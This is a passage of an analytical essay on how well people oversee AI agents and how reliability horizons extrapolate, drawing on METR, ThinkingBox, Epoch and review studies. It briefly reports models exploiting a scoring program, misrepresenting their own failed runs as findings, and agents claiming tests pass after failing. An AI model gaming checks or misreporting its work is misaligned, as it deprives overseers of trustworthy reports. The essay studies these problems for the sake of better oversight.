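| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

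Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check's rate stayed the same. Research on vigilance would predict this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless the timing was random, some of the drop may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who approved everything without reading would have got there sooner.

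Figures from real use are consistent with inattention. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, though a perfectly careful user would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless. Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and 62% had at some point either turned prompts off or chosen not to see them again for shell commands.

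Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Some of those rejections come from people who have changed their minds, but at that rate users are evidently not approving plans automatically. The low detection rate for single commands may therefore not apply to plans, which involve larger decisions.

The experiment has several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to justify making it the default. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a deleted database would not have harmed them. A developer whose own customers' records were at risk might read more carefully. But the testers were probably more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

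The comparison also covers only the errors that the automated check was built to catch, which are actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The refund defect was none of these. People's detection rates also vary widely with the type of error, and were around 40% in the planted-error studies described earlier. The comparison leaves out false alarms too, so a useless check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

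Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense if people review a single important change much more attentively than the sixtieth prompt of an afternoon, but the experiment didn't test whether they do.

### Estimating the errors that nobody noticed

A firm can measure its own reviewers in much the same way. Suppose it plants 20 errors in an agent's work, and a reviewer finds five of them along with eight real errors. The reviewer's detection rate for planted errors is 25%. If the rate is the same for real errors, the work contained 8 / 0.25, or 32, real errors, and the reviewer missed 24 of them.

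The estimate depends on planting errors that are about as hard to find as real ones. That is difficult when the real ones are unknown, and obvious planted errors make the reviewer seem more thorough than he or she is. The sample also has to be large enough to limit the effect of chance. If the reviewer had happened to find seven planted errors instead of five, the estimate would have fallen from 32 to 23. The firm must also remove every planted error before anyone uses the work.

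Mitchell and colleagues recommend routinely testing overseers with planted errors, which they call canaries. A reviewer who misses several could take a break or move to other work. Bainbridge thought a related idea, artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system.

A firm can avoid planting errors by having two people check the same work independently. Biologists use this method to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. Similarly, if one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10 and six of these are the same, the second reviewer has found half of the first one's errors. The second reviewer probably found about half of all the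 errors, so the total is about 20. Together they found 16, which leaves about four. The general formula is

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

Anthropic's experiment is a good test of this method because the true number of dangerous commands is known. The testers caught 143 and the automated check caught 937, with 137 caught by both. The method therefore estimates a total of 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978. The true number was 1,053, so the estimate was too low by 75, or 7%.

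The estimate was too low because the two checkers weren't independent. The automated check caught 96% of the commands that testers refused, but only 88% of those they approved, probably because some commands were easier for both people and software to recognize as dangerous. Independent checkers would both have caught about 127 of the same commands. The actual overlap was 137, which made it look as if fewer commands were left to find.

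People use this method to estimate how many errors remain, and a 7% error in the total can make that figure far too low. The testers and the check caught 943 commands between them, so the estimate implies that 35 escaped both. The real number was 110, about three times as many. The underestimate could be much worse with two AI reviewers built on the same model, because they may miss the same errors, and their close agreement would then suggest that almost nothing was left. This kind of estimate is best treated as a minimum whenever both checkers tend to find the same errors easy.

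### Inspecting what the agent leaves behind

Some errors are easier to find by checking the result than by reading the agent's account of it. Gorman (2026) suspects in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* that many reports of agents working unaided for days describe silent failures, but gives no count. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) counted such failures in ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft, in *One Success Isn't Reliability*.

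ThinkingBox contains 507 invented workflows in online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support and a consulting firm's IT and HR support. A language model plays a customer or employee who often leaves out information the agent needs. The agent must ask for it, follow the company's written policy and change the right records. A program then compares the final database with the correct one and fails the run if anything is wrong, missing or extra. For 30 of the workflows, an AI judge also checks the agent's closing message.

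Each model attempted every workflow 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 66.5%. It succeeded every time on 241 workflows and failed every time on 106. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had similar success rates, 58.3% and 57.4%, but Astra succeeded every time on 231 workflows and Kimi-K3 on only 68.

Li and colleagues then examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models to see how many would have looked finished to someone who didn't inspect the database.

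| Signs that the work was finished | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent closed the conversation normally, with no open question | 84.9% |
| It had also used a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool response also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

Two-thirds of the failures therefore looked successful. A user would probably care more about the share of successful-looking runs that were wrong, and the study's counts give a minimum for it. The 12 models made 121,680 valid runs, of which 41,827 succeeded and 53,697 failed but looked successful. Even if none of the successes looked like failures, at least 56% of the successful-looking runs were wrong. Weak models account for much of this. If Claude Opus 5's failures looked successful as often as the average model's, about a quarter of its successful-looking runs would be wrong.

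These signs are cruder than a real review, and someone who read the whole record could often do better. Li and colleagues attributed about 80% of failures to a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful search that the agent didn't recover from, all of which leave traces. In one failed run, an employee with read-only access to an application asked for permission to make changes. The tool rejected the agent's request because the employee already had access, and the agent never solved the problem. A reviewer could have seen the error message in the record.

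The great advantage of checking the final state is that it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But someone has to define the correct state first, and Li and colleagues left out workflows with several defensible outcomes. A billing system can be rebuilt correctly in many ways, so the firm could check only particular results, such as whether customers' balances match under the old and new code. Most of the ThinkingBox checks also don't cover what the agent tells the user, so an agent that issued the right refund but told the customer the wrong amount would usually pass.

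### Waiting for errors to surface

Errors that a reviewer misses may be found later, when something breaks and someone reverts the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks reverts and code review at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

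Output per active developer doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose only by half, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

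These shares and the growth in volume suggest that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. But the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. In most of the remaining human reviews, the reviewer approved the change without comment.

Reverts declined slightly as a share of pull requests. This may be because automated reviewers did the job well enough, or because the lost human reviews hadn't been catching much. But someone has to notice a problem before reverting a change, so the revert rate also depends on how often people detect problems. He and colleagues warn that many defects, incidents and maintenance problems don't lead to reverts, and that rapid growth in pull requests dilutes the revert rate, so they conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop.

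They also checked whether developers opened more bug fixes in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, and found no clear sign that they did. That test would have missed the billing firm's refund defect, which took six weeks to surface. A firm that relies on later problems as evidence needs to wait at least as long as its slowest errors usually take to appear, which could be a year for a yearly billing run.

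Human review at this company declined for code written by people as well as code written by AI. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments after the goal was set. Evidence from public projects is also mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often in AI-related projects from 224 organisations, typically by about eight percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among the contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-written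 pull requests received no review, and another in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. Reviewers seem to take AI-written code seriously when they look at it, but a growing share of changes gets no human review.

### Whether people can step in where it matters

Anthropic accepts that people can't check everything an agent does, but argues that good oversight requires only "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. On this view, if people catch few problems when answering routine approval prompts, that is a reason to have fewer prompts. It is only weak evidence of how well people supervise when they choose what to check.

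The best evidence for this reply is that experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, though they approve fewer actions one by one. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that people pay attention when a decision is worth their time. Because Claude Code stops to ask questions, users don't have to notice every difficult point on their own.

None of this shows that people catch the errors that matter. A rise in interruptions could mean that users notice a larger share of errors, that the agent makes more errors, or that users interrupt more often without need. The agent asks only about problems it recognises. In the billing job, it asked which provider should handle old refunds, but not whether customers' balances should include refunds.

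Another difficulty is that the longest Claude Code turns in Anthropic's data lasted more than 45 minutes, which exceeds Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance. The limit may not apply directly, because the vigilance experiments used displays on which almost nothing happened, whereas an agent produces a constant stream of text. A user can also read the results afterwards instead of watching. Too much information causes other problems, which those experiments didn't measure.

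Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Agents do differ from search engines in this way, but that doesn't show that people can't adapt, and the behaviour of experienced users suggests that some already have. Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the suggestion that better explanations will solve the problem, saying that explanations also take attention to read and can make people trust a wrong answer more.

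The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose have much in common with Anthropic's reply. They want agents to work within set limits, so that people only have to decide questions that need judgement, and to finish a logical unit of work before presenting the changes together for review. Software would check whatever doesn't require judgement. They go further than Anthropic in asking organisations to look after the reviewers. Reviewers would record their own view before seeing the agent's, regularly do some of the work without AI, and not review work they would benefit from approving. An organisation could also watch for warning signs, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

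The disagreement is partly about what share of errors users catch, which an experiment could measure. Researchers could plant the same errors in three groups of sessions. In one group users would approve each action, in another they would review finished batches, and in the last they would let the agent run and interrupt when they saw fit. Anthropic's experiment covers only the first arrangement. If users in the other groups caught most of the serious errors, a clean record under those arrangements would be much stronger evidence that the agent is reliable than a long list of approved prompts.

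## Whether success at 50% predicts success at 99%

If reviewers miss many of an agent's errors, the agent must rarely make errors in work that no one will fully check. METR's best-known figure, the 50% horizon, is the task length at which an agent fails half the time. That failure rate is far too high for work such as running a firm's billing system. Anyone who uses the 50% horizon to decide what to delegate is therefore assuming that it also roughly indicates what the agent can do 99% of the time.

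The view that more capable models can be trusted with longer work depends on the assumption that the 99% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. If it is, the two grow together, and a firm that needs high reliability just has to wait longer. If the fraction differs between models, or shrinks as models improve, evaluators have to measure reliability separately, as Rabanser and colleagues argue.

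### If every step carries the same risk

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple model in which an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and can't repair a mistake. The agent completes n steps with probability pⁿ, so at a success rate of s it can manage ln(s) / ln(p) steps.

| Success per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at a 99% success rate |
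|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is, because raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes feasible tasks ten times longer. But in every row of the table, the tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time are only about 1/69 as long as those it can complete 50% of the time.

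Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, using human working time in place of steps. Suppose the agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of work, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon, or the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

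Setting the success rate to 80% gives t = h × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), so the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. For the billing job, which would take a person 24 working hours, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 66% chance of success. To have a 99% chance, it would need a 50% horizon of about 1,650 hours, or 41 working weeks.

### Where the half-life model goes wrong

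METR also publishes 80% horizons, which can be used to test the model. Ord did this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5, and the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's February 2026 table.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | 80% horizon estimated by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
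| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

The prediction is too high in every row. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), likewise found 80% horizons about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts a third. The last row probably overstates the error, because both Opus 4.6 figures date from before METR removed its penalty on steep curves. Removing it lowered the 50% horizon to about 12 hours. The penalty also widened the ratio between the two horizons, which on METR's curve depends only on steepness.

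Much of the gap could arise because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard. Of the tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

In an invented example, an agent does equal numbers of hard and easy tasks. Its half-life is one hour on the hard tasks and 20 hours on the easy ones, and Ord's model holds exactly for each kind. Overall, its success rate falls to 50% at 3 hours 14 minutes. From that figure, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 63 minutes, but the true horizon is 41 minutes because success on the hard tasks drops quickly as they get longer. At ten hours, the model's prediction is too low. It predicts 12% success, but the agent succeeds 35% of the time, nearly always on easy tasks. Ord's paper mentions this possibility in a footnote.

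A firm may therefore improve reliability more by choosing the right kind of job than by choosing shorter jobs. If it could recognise the third of tasks on which GPT-5 succeeded in every run, it could delegate them at full length. But each task was run only about six times, and an agent with a 90% success rate on a task would pass all six runs more than half the time.

Shortening tasks may also improve reliability least at the lengths where people hope to find 99% reliability. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so an agent that fails 5% of half-hour tasks may fail nearly 5% of five-minute tasks.

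### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a curve from survival analysis, the Weibull, in which the risk of failure can change with task length:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the risk per minute is constant, as in Ord's model. When k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated a k below 1 for every AI model, typically between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for the people METR timed. Ord accepted this evidence against the constant-risk model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

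If the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, more of the failures come early. For a given 50% horizon, this raises the success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and lowers it on shorter ones, so the 99% horizon shrinks. METR's own curve has a similar effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) corresponds to a β of about 0.87. The next table uses GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, except in the last column, which uses 40 hours, about the level of the best current models.

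| Curve | GPT-5's 80% horizon | GPT-5's 99% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 35 minutes |
| METR's curve, average steepness | 28 minutes | 41 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Falling risk, k = 0.6 | 21 minutes | 7 seconds | 2 minutes |

METR's estimate of 25 minutes for GPT-5's 80% horizon lies between the last two curves, and the rest of the data doesn't settle which is better. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted seven AI models better than METR's curve did and another seven worse. The two curves nearly coincide between success rates of 20% and 80%, where most of the evidence is. At 99%, Ord puts the Weibull horizon at a twentieth of METR's, a larger difference than these typical values give. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

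Extrapolating METR's published time horizons to 99% success gives unreliable results. The curve through GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons reaches 99% at a task length of 29 seconds, while the curve for Opus 4.6 reaches it at 9 seconds. The estimates come from different task suites, but Opus 4.6 is a much stronger model and is unlikely to be less reliable on very short tasks. Its curve is probably too flat.

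Hamilton suggests that a falling risk of failure may reflect an ability to overcome problems, and that people are better at this than agents. The data can't confirm this, because they record whether a run succeeded but not when a failed run went wrong. The falling risk comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce it even if the agent never recovered from a mistake.

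The same doubt applies to people. The people METR timed succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, and on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. If their risk of failure were constant over time, they would succeed on only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles beyond three hours, when it should square the rate.) The slower decline may mean that people are good at recovering from mistakes, but Ord points out that a mixture of stronger and weaker people would also produce it.

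### Errors that lead to more errors

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely, which would raise the risk of error as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues tested for this with an exercise that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

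All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was getting the whole sequence right less than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall below half.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more often the model made a mistake at turn 100. Larger models coped better with a long record, but not with one full of mistakes. Sinha and colleagues think errors lead to more errors because models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, which after a series of errors is with another error.

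Models that reason in writing before they answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Leading agents now use such models, so this cause of compounding probably matters less than it did. Reasoning also made much longer sequences possible. In a version with many additions in one turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432. If GPT-5's risk of error were the same at every step, it could handle only about 98 steps at 99% accuracy.

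The exercise doesn't account for agents noticing an error and going back, which a coding agent can do whenever a test fails. But agents often don't recover from problems, as happened in most of the failed runs in ThinkingBox.

### How success falls with task length in *Beyond pass@1*

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested the effect of task length directly. They built 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, split equally among four ranges of estimated human time. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 runs in total. The table shows success rates with the simpler scaffold. The predictions follow the paper's method, which treats each range as twice as long as the one before and assumes a constant risk of failure.

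| | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek V3, predicted | | 86.3% | 74.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, predicted | | 57.5% | 33.0% | 10.9% |

Khanal and colleagues' data mostly suggest that success falls more slowly than the half-life model predicts from a constant risk. Eight of the ten models did better than predicted on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and all ten did on the longest tasks. Doubling also understates how much the tasks differ in length, since a task of over two hours is at least 24 times as long as one of five minutes. Khanal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that success falls faster than predicted, citing Qwen3 30B's result on tasks of 30 minutes to two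 hours. They attribute the faster fall to errors that persist from step to step.

Human time is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, scores that gave credit for partly finished work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing.

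The paper defines its "reliability decay curve" by pass^k, the chance that all k repeated runs of a task succeed, but it plots average success instead. Based on those averages, DeepSeek V3's pass^3 would be between 80% and 93% on the shortest tasks and between 51% and 80% on the longest, depending on how much the failures cluster on the same tasks.

Khanal and colleagues also found that, for the best models, results varied about 2.5 times as much on longer tasks as on shorter ones, and they treat this as a sign of capability. But the lower success rate on longer tasks explains most of the increase. Pass-or-fail results vary most when the success rate is near 50%, so a fall from 93% to 83% more than doubles the variance.

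They recommend dividing a long task into short ones and restarting the agent for each, and estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success on the longest tasks from 80% to 93%. But 93% is the success rate for a single piece, so a job with eight pieces that must all succeed would succeed only 55% of the time, which is worse than leaving the job whole.

Dividing the work helps if a check catches the failed pieces. With a perfect check and one independent retry, each piece would succeed 99.5% of the time and the whole job 96%, a large gain with no improvement in the model. Retrying doesn't help with pieces that the agent fails every time, and the gain is smaller if the check misses errors, as the refund defect shows.

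The study covers only open-weight models, and it stopped runs that exceeded a limit on steps or text. That limit could affect long tasks most. The study is better evidence of how the shape of the decline differs between kinds of work than of how capable the best agents are.

### Whether the 99% horizon will follow the same trend

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been so alike. In its original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213.

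If METR is right and the ratios stay fixed, the 50% horizon predicts the 99% horizon, which reaches the same length after a delay. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be about 22 months with a constant risk, 28 months on METR's average curve, and 37 months with a falling risk and a k of 0.6. The 50% horizon of the best models reached about a working week in November 2026, so the 99% horizon of the best models would reach that length between autumn 2028 and the end of 2029.

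However, the similarity between the two trends is weaker evidence than it seems. Kwa of METR points out that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because both horizons come from the same curve with two parameters. If a model improves on very hard tasks, the fitted curve can flatten and its 80% horizon can fall, even if it does no worse on easier ones. Kwa calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought" and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curves predicted unseen results better around both 50% and 80%. Moss argues in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

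The 50% and 80% trends also seemed to separate in early 2026. In the discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, one reader noted that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, while its 50% horizon had jumped. Readers suspected noise in the 50% figures, which is plausible because METR had so few long tasks. If they were right, the more newsworthy 50% figure was less reliable than the 80% figure.

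Some critics question whether a fixed success rate is the right standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents' success rate with people's at each task length, and finds much steeper progress on that measure. The comparison is a reasonable way to judge whether an agent could replace a person, since people also fail more on longer tasks. It is less useful to a firm that needs correct work whoever does it. People who give up on a task also usually say so, whereas an agent that has failed may report that all tests pass.

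No one can yet measure a 99% horizon directly. Kwa estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. METR's January 2026 suite had 228 tasks in total, and *How to game the METR plot* counted only six between two and four hours in the earlier suite. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

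## Whether test results carry over to ordinary work

Even an exact 99% horizon would only describe how an agent performs on METR's tasks, and most delegated work is different. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, and that the goal can change along the way. Colleagues may also disagree about whether the finished work is good.

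### What tests leave out

A test writer has to decide in advance what counts as success and tell the agent everything it needs to know. In ordinary work, finding this out is often part of the job, so a test can overstate how well an agent would handle a two-line request. METR (2026) found in June that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, occasionally misread the finer points of difficult tasks even when the instructions were careful. But a test can also understate how well an agent would do in ordinary work, because the agent has nobody to ask. The billing developer settled the question about old refunds with a short answer. In a test that left the point unclear, the agent would have had to guess, and a wrong guess could have failed the whole run.

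Automatic scoring checks only what the test's author thought of, which is how the refund defect got through. Some models also exploit the scoring program, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Automatic scoring can also be too strict, giving no credit for work that is nearly right. If an agent moves the whole billing system correctly except for one setting, the program records a failure, even though the developer can fix the setting and still save most of three days.

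METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a newcomer, but an employee of five years can finish sooner because they know why a strange piece of code is there and whom to ask about it. If the firm's own developer needs only one day for the three-day billing job, an agent with a 24-hour horizon on METR's measure has an eight-hour horizon when measured by that developer's time. The agent lacks the developer's knowledge too, but a firm can supply some of it in the form of old decisions, documentation and notes from earlier sessions. An agent with this information might do better than its test results suggest.

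Mistakes in a test also do no lasting harm. If an agent deletes a test database, the evaluator starts a new one, and an agent that causes damage and then repairs it might still pass. A success rate therefore leaves out harm that would matter a great deal to a firm. But a firm with a lot at stake can take precautions that a standard test doesn't include, such as having a second agent check the work before it takes effect.

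### The same work, scored in two ways

These effects change the results in opposite directions, so measurement is needed to show which is larger. In August 2025, METR tried to measure the effect of automatic scoring. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year. On 38% of the tasks, the agent's code passed the tests written by the projects' developers. METR then had people judge whether the projects could accept the code as it stood, and none of the code they reviewed was good enough.

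The agent often got the main function right but left out tests or documentation, or wrote code that was badly formatted or hard to maintain. METR estimated that the attempts that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of a developer's time, about a third of what the whole task would have taken. At best, the agent would therefore have saved two-thirds of the work on 38% of the tasks, or about a quarter of the developers' time. Judging by the 38% alone would overestimate how useful the agent was, while judging by the zero alone would underestimate it.

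Current models are far stronger, so these figures are weak evidence of how they perform. The comparison is still useful because it used the same agent and tasks and changed only the scoring.

### METR's tasks that need judgement

In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR included AI research tasks that require judgement and have results that are hard to check quickly. One was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Yet Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

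Both results can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would use. The verdict on usefulness matters more to a manager who wants to delegate the job. The ratings are better evidence of how fast models are improving, although people can disagree about what counts as "borderline".

Models did worse than people on another METR task, which was to score philosophical arguments. METR had been using similar material for some months. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on a conceptual reasoning dataset, a collection of rated arguments, and on Sunlight, a task in which an agent researches an open question and writes a report. Three weeks later, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on the same dataset.

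The only answer key for tests of this kind is other people's opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows how much work it takes to make those opinions usable. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals, using only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence.

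Human researchers agree with the resulting preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. With only 92 pairs, chance could shift the model's score by about ten points either way, so the result is weak evidence that Fable 5 does better than guessing. The selection also favours pairs on which people agree, and the gap between the model and the researchers might differ on harder choices. A model also gets no credit in such a test for being right when the researchers are wrong.

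A model can be very strong at checkable work and still show poor judgment on open-ended work. Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, but on a more open-ended research task, METR saw it choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, even though METR couldn't establish the limit of the model's ability with its 38 hard software tasks.

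### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI draws realistic tasks from its own staff's jobs. In February 2026, senior researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his work to AI, which failed every task. Epoch has since built a larger collection of tasks called the Epoch Automation Reports, which includes graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, as an employee would.

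In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks. People grade each result by hand against a rubric of what Epoch would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% means Epoch could safely automate the task. In November, Hong tested six models, including newer versions of those two. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, but no model met the employee standard on any task.

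A model can meet most of a rubric and still complete nothing. Suppose each task has 20 items and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real rubric items aren't independent or equally hard, but the table shows why the task completion rate can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Hong and colleagues warn that the last items may also be the hardest. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

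Some of the faults would be hard to notice in a finished report. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In a design task, Epoch's designer drew a simple graph, but Fable 5.1 produced one too crowded to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

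In November the models' research plans reused existing ideas, and the models tended to settle for their first attempt. They had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for any firm that plans to have an agent review its own work.

There were exceptions. Two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre. That level is below Epoch's standard for employees but may be good enough for some buyers. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task before the October results, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work.

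Dropping solved tasks hides progress, though it makes sense for a test of what models can't yet do. If five tasks average 65% and a sixth scores 100%, removing the sixth lowers the average from 71% to 65%. Epoch is also a single small organisation, and not everyone shares its preferences in graphs. Its results are most informative for firms that do similar research and hold it to a similar standard.

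### Freelance projects that a client would pay for

Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, launched the Remote Labor Index in late 2025 to cover a much wider range of work. It uses paid projects from freelance platforms such as Upwork, in 23 sectors including architecture, video editing, jewellery design and data analysis. Evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's and judge whether a client would pay for it. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects at launch and 4.17% by mid-2026.

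Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who leads policy research at Scale AI and worked on the index, told Dunham that agents can complete parts of a project but can rarely complete all of it reliably. For example, nobody will pay for an attractive window design if its dimensions are wrong. Agents did better at designing logos, and evaluators sometimes preferred their logos to a person's.

The index contains 240 projects, according to a reader's comment on Epoch's October post, so the two percentages correspond to six projects and ten. The score therefore rose by two-thirds in about six months, and if that rate continued it would double about every eight months. But luck could easily produce a difference of four projects, so the data can't show whether progress is fast or has stalled.

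The June figure is also for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so it can't show how the models of late 2026 would do. And many of the projects depend on visual skills that METR's software tasks hardly use. In 2025 METR estimated that agents' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer by sight than when they wrote software. An agent might therefore fail at jewellery design because it sees poorly, which would reveal little about how it handles vague instructions or work that is hard to check.

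### A fixed delay or slower progress

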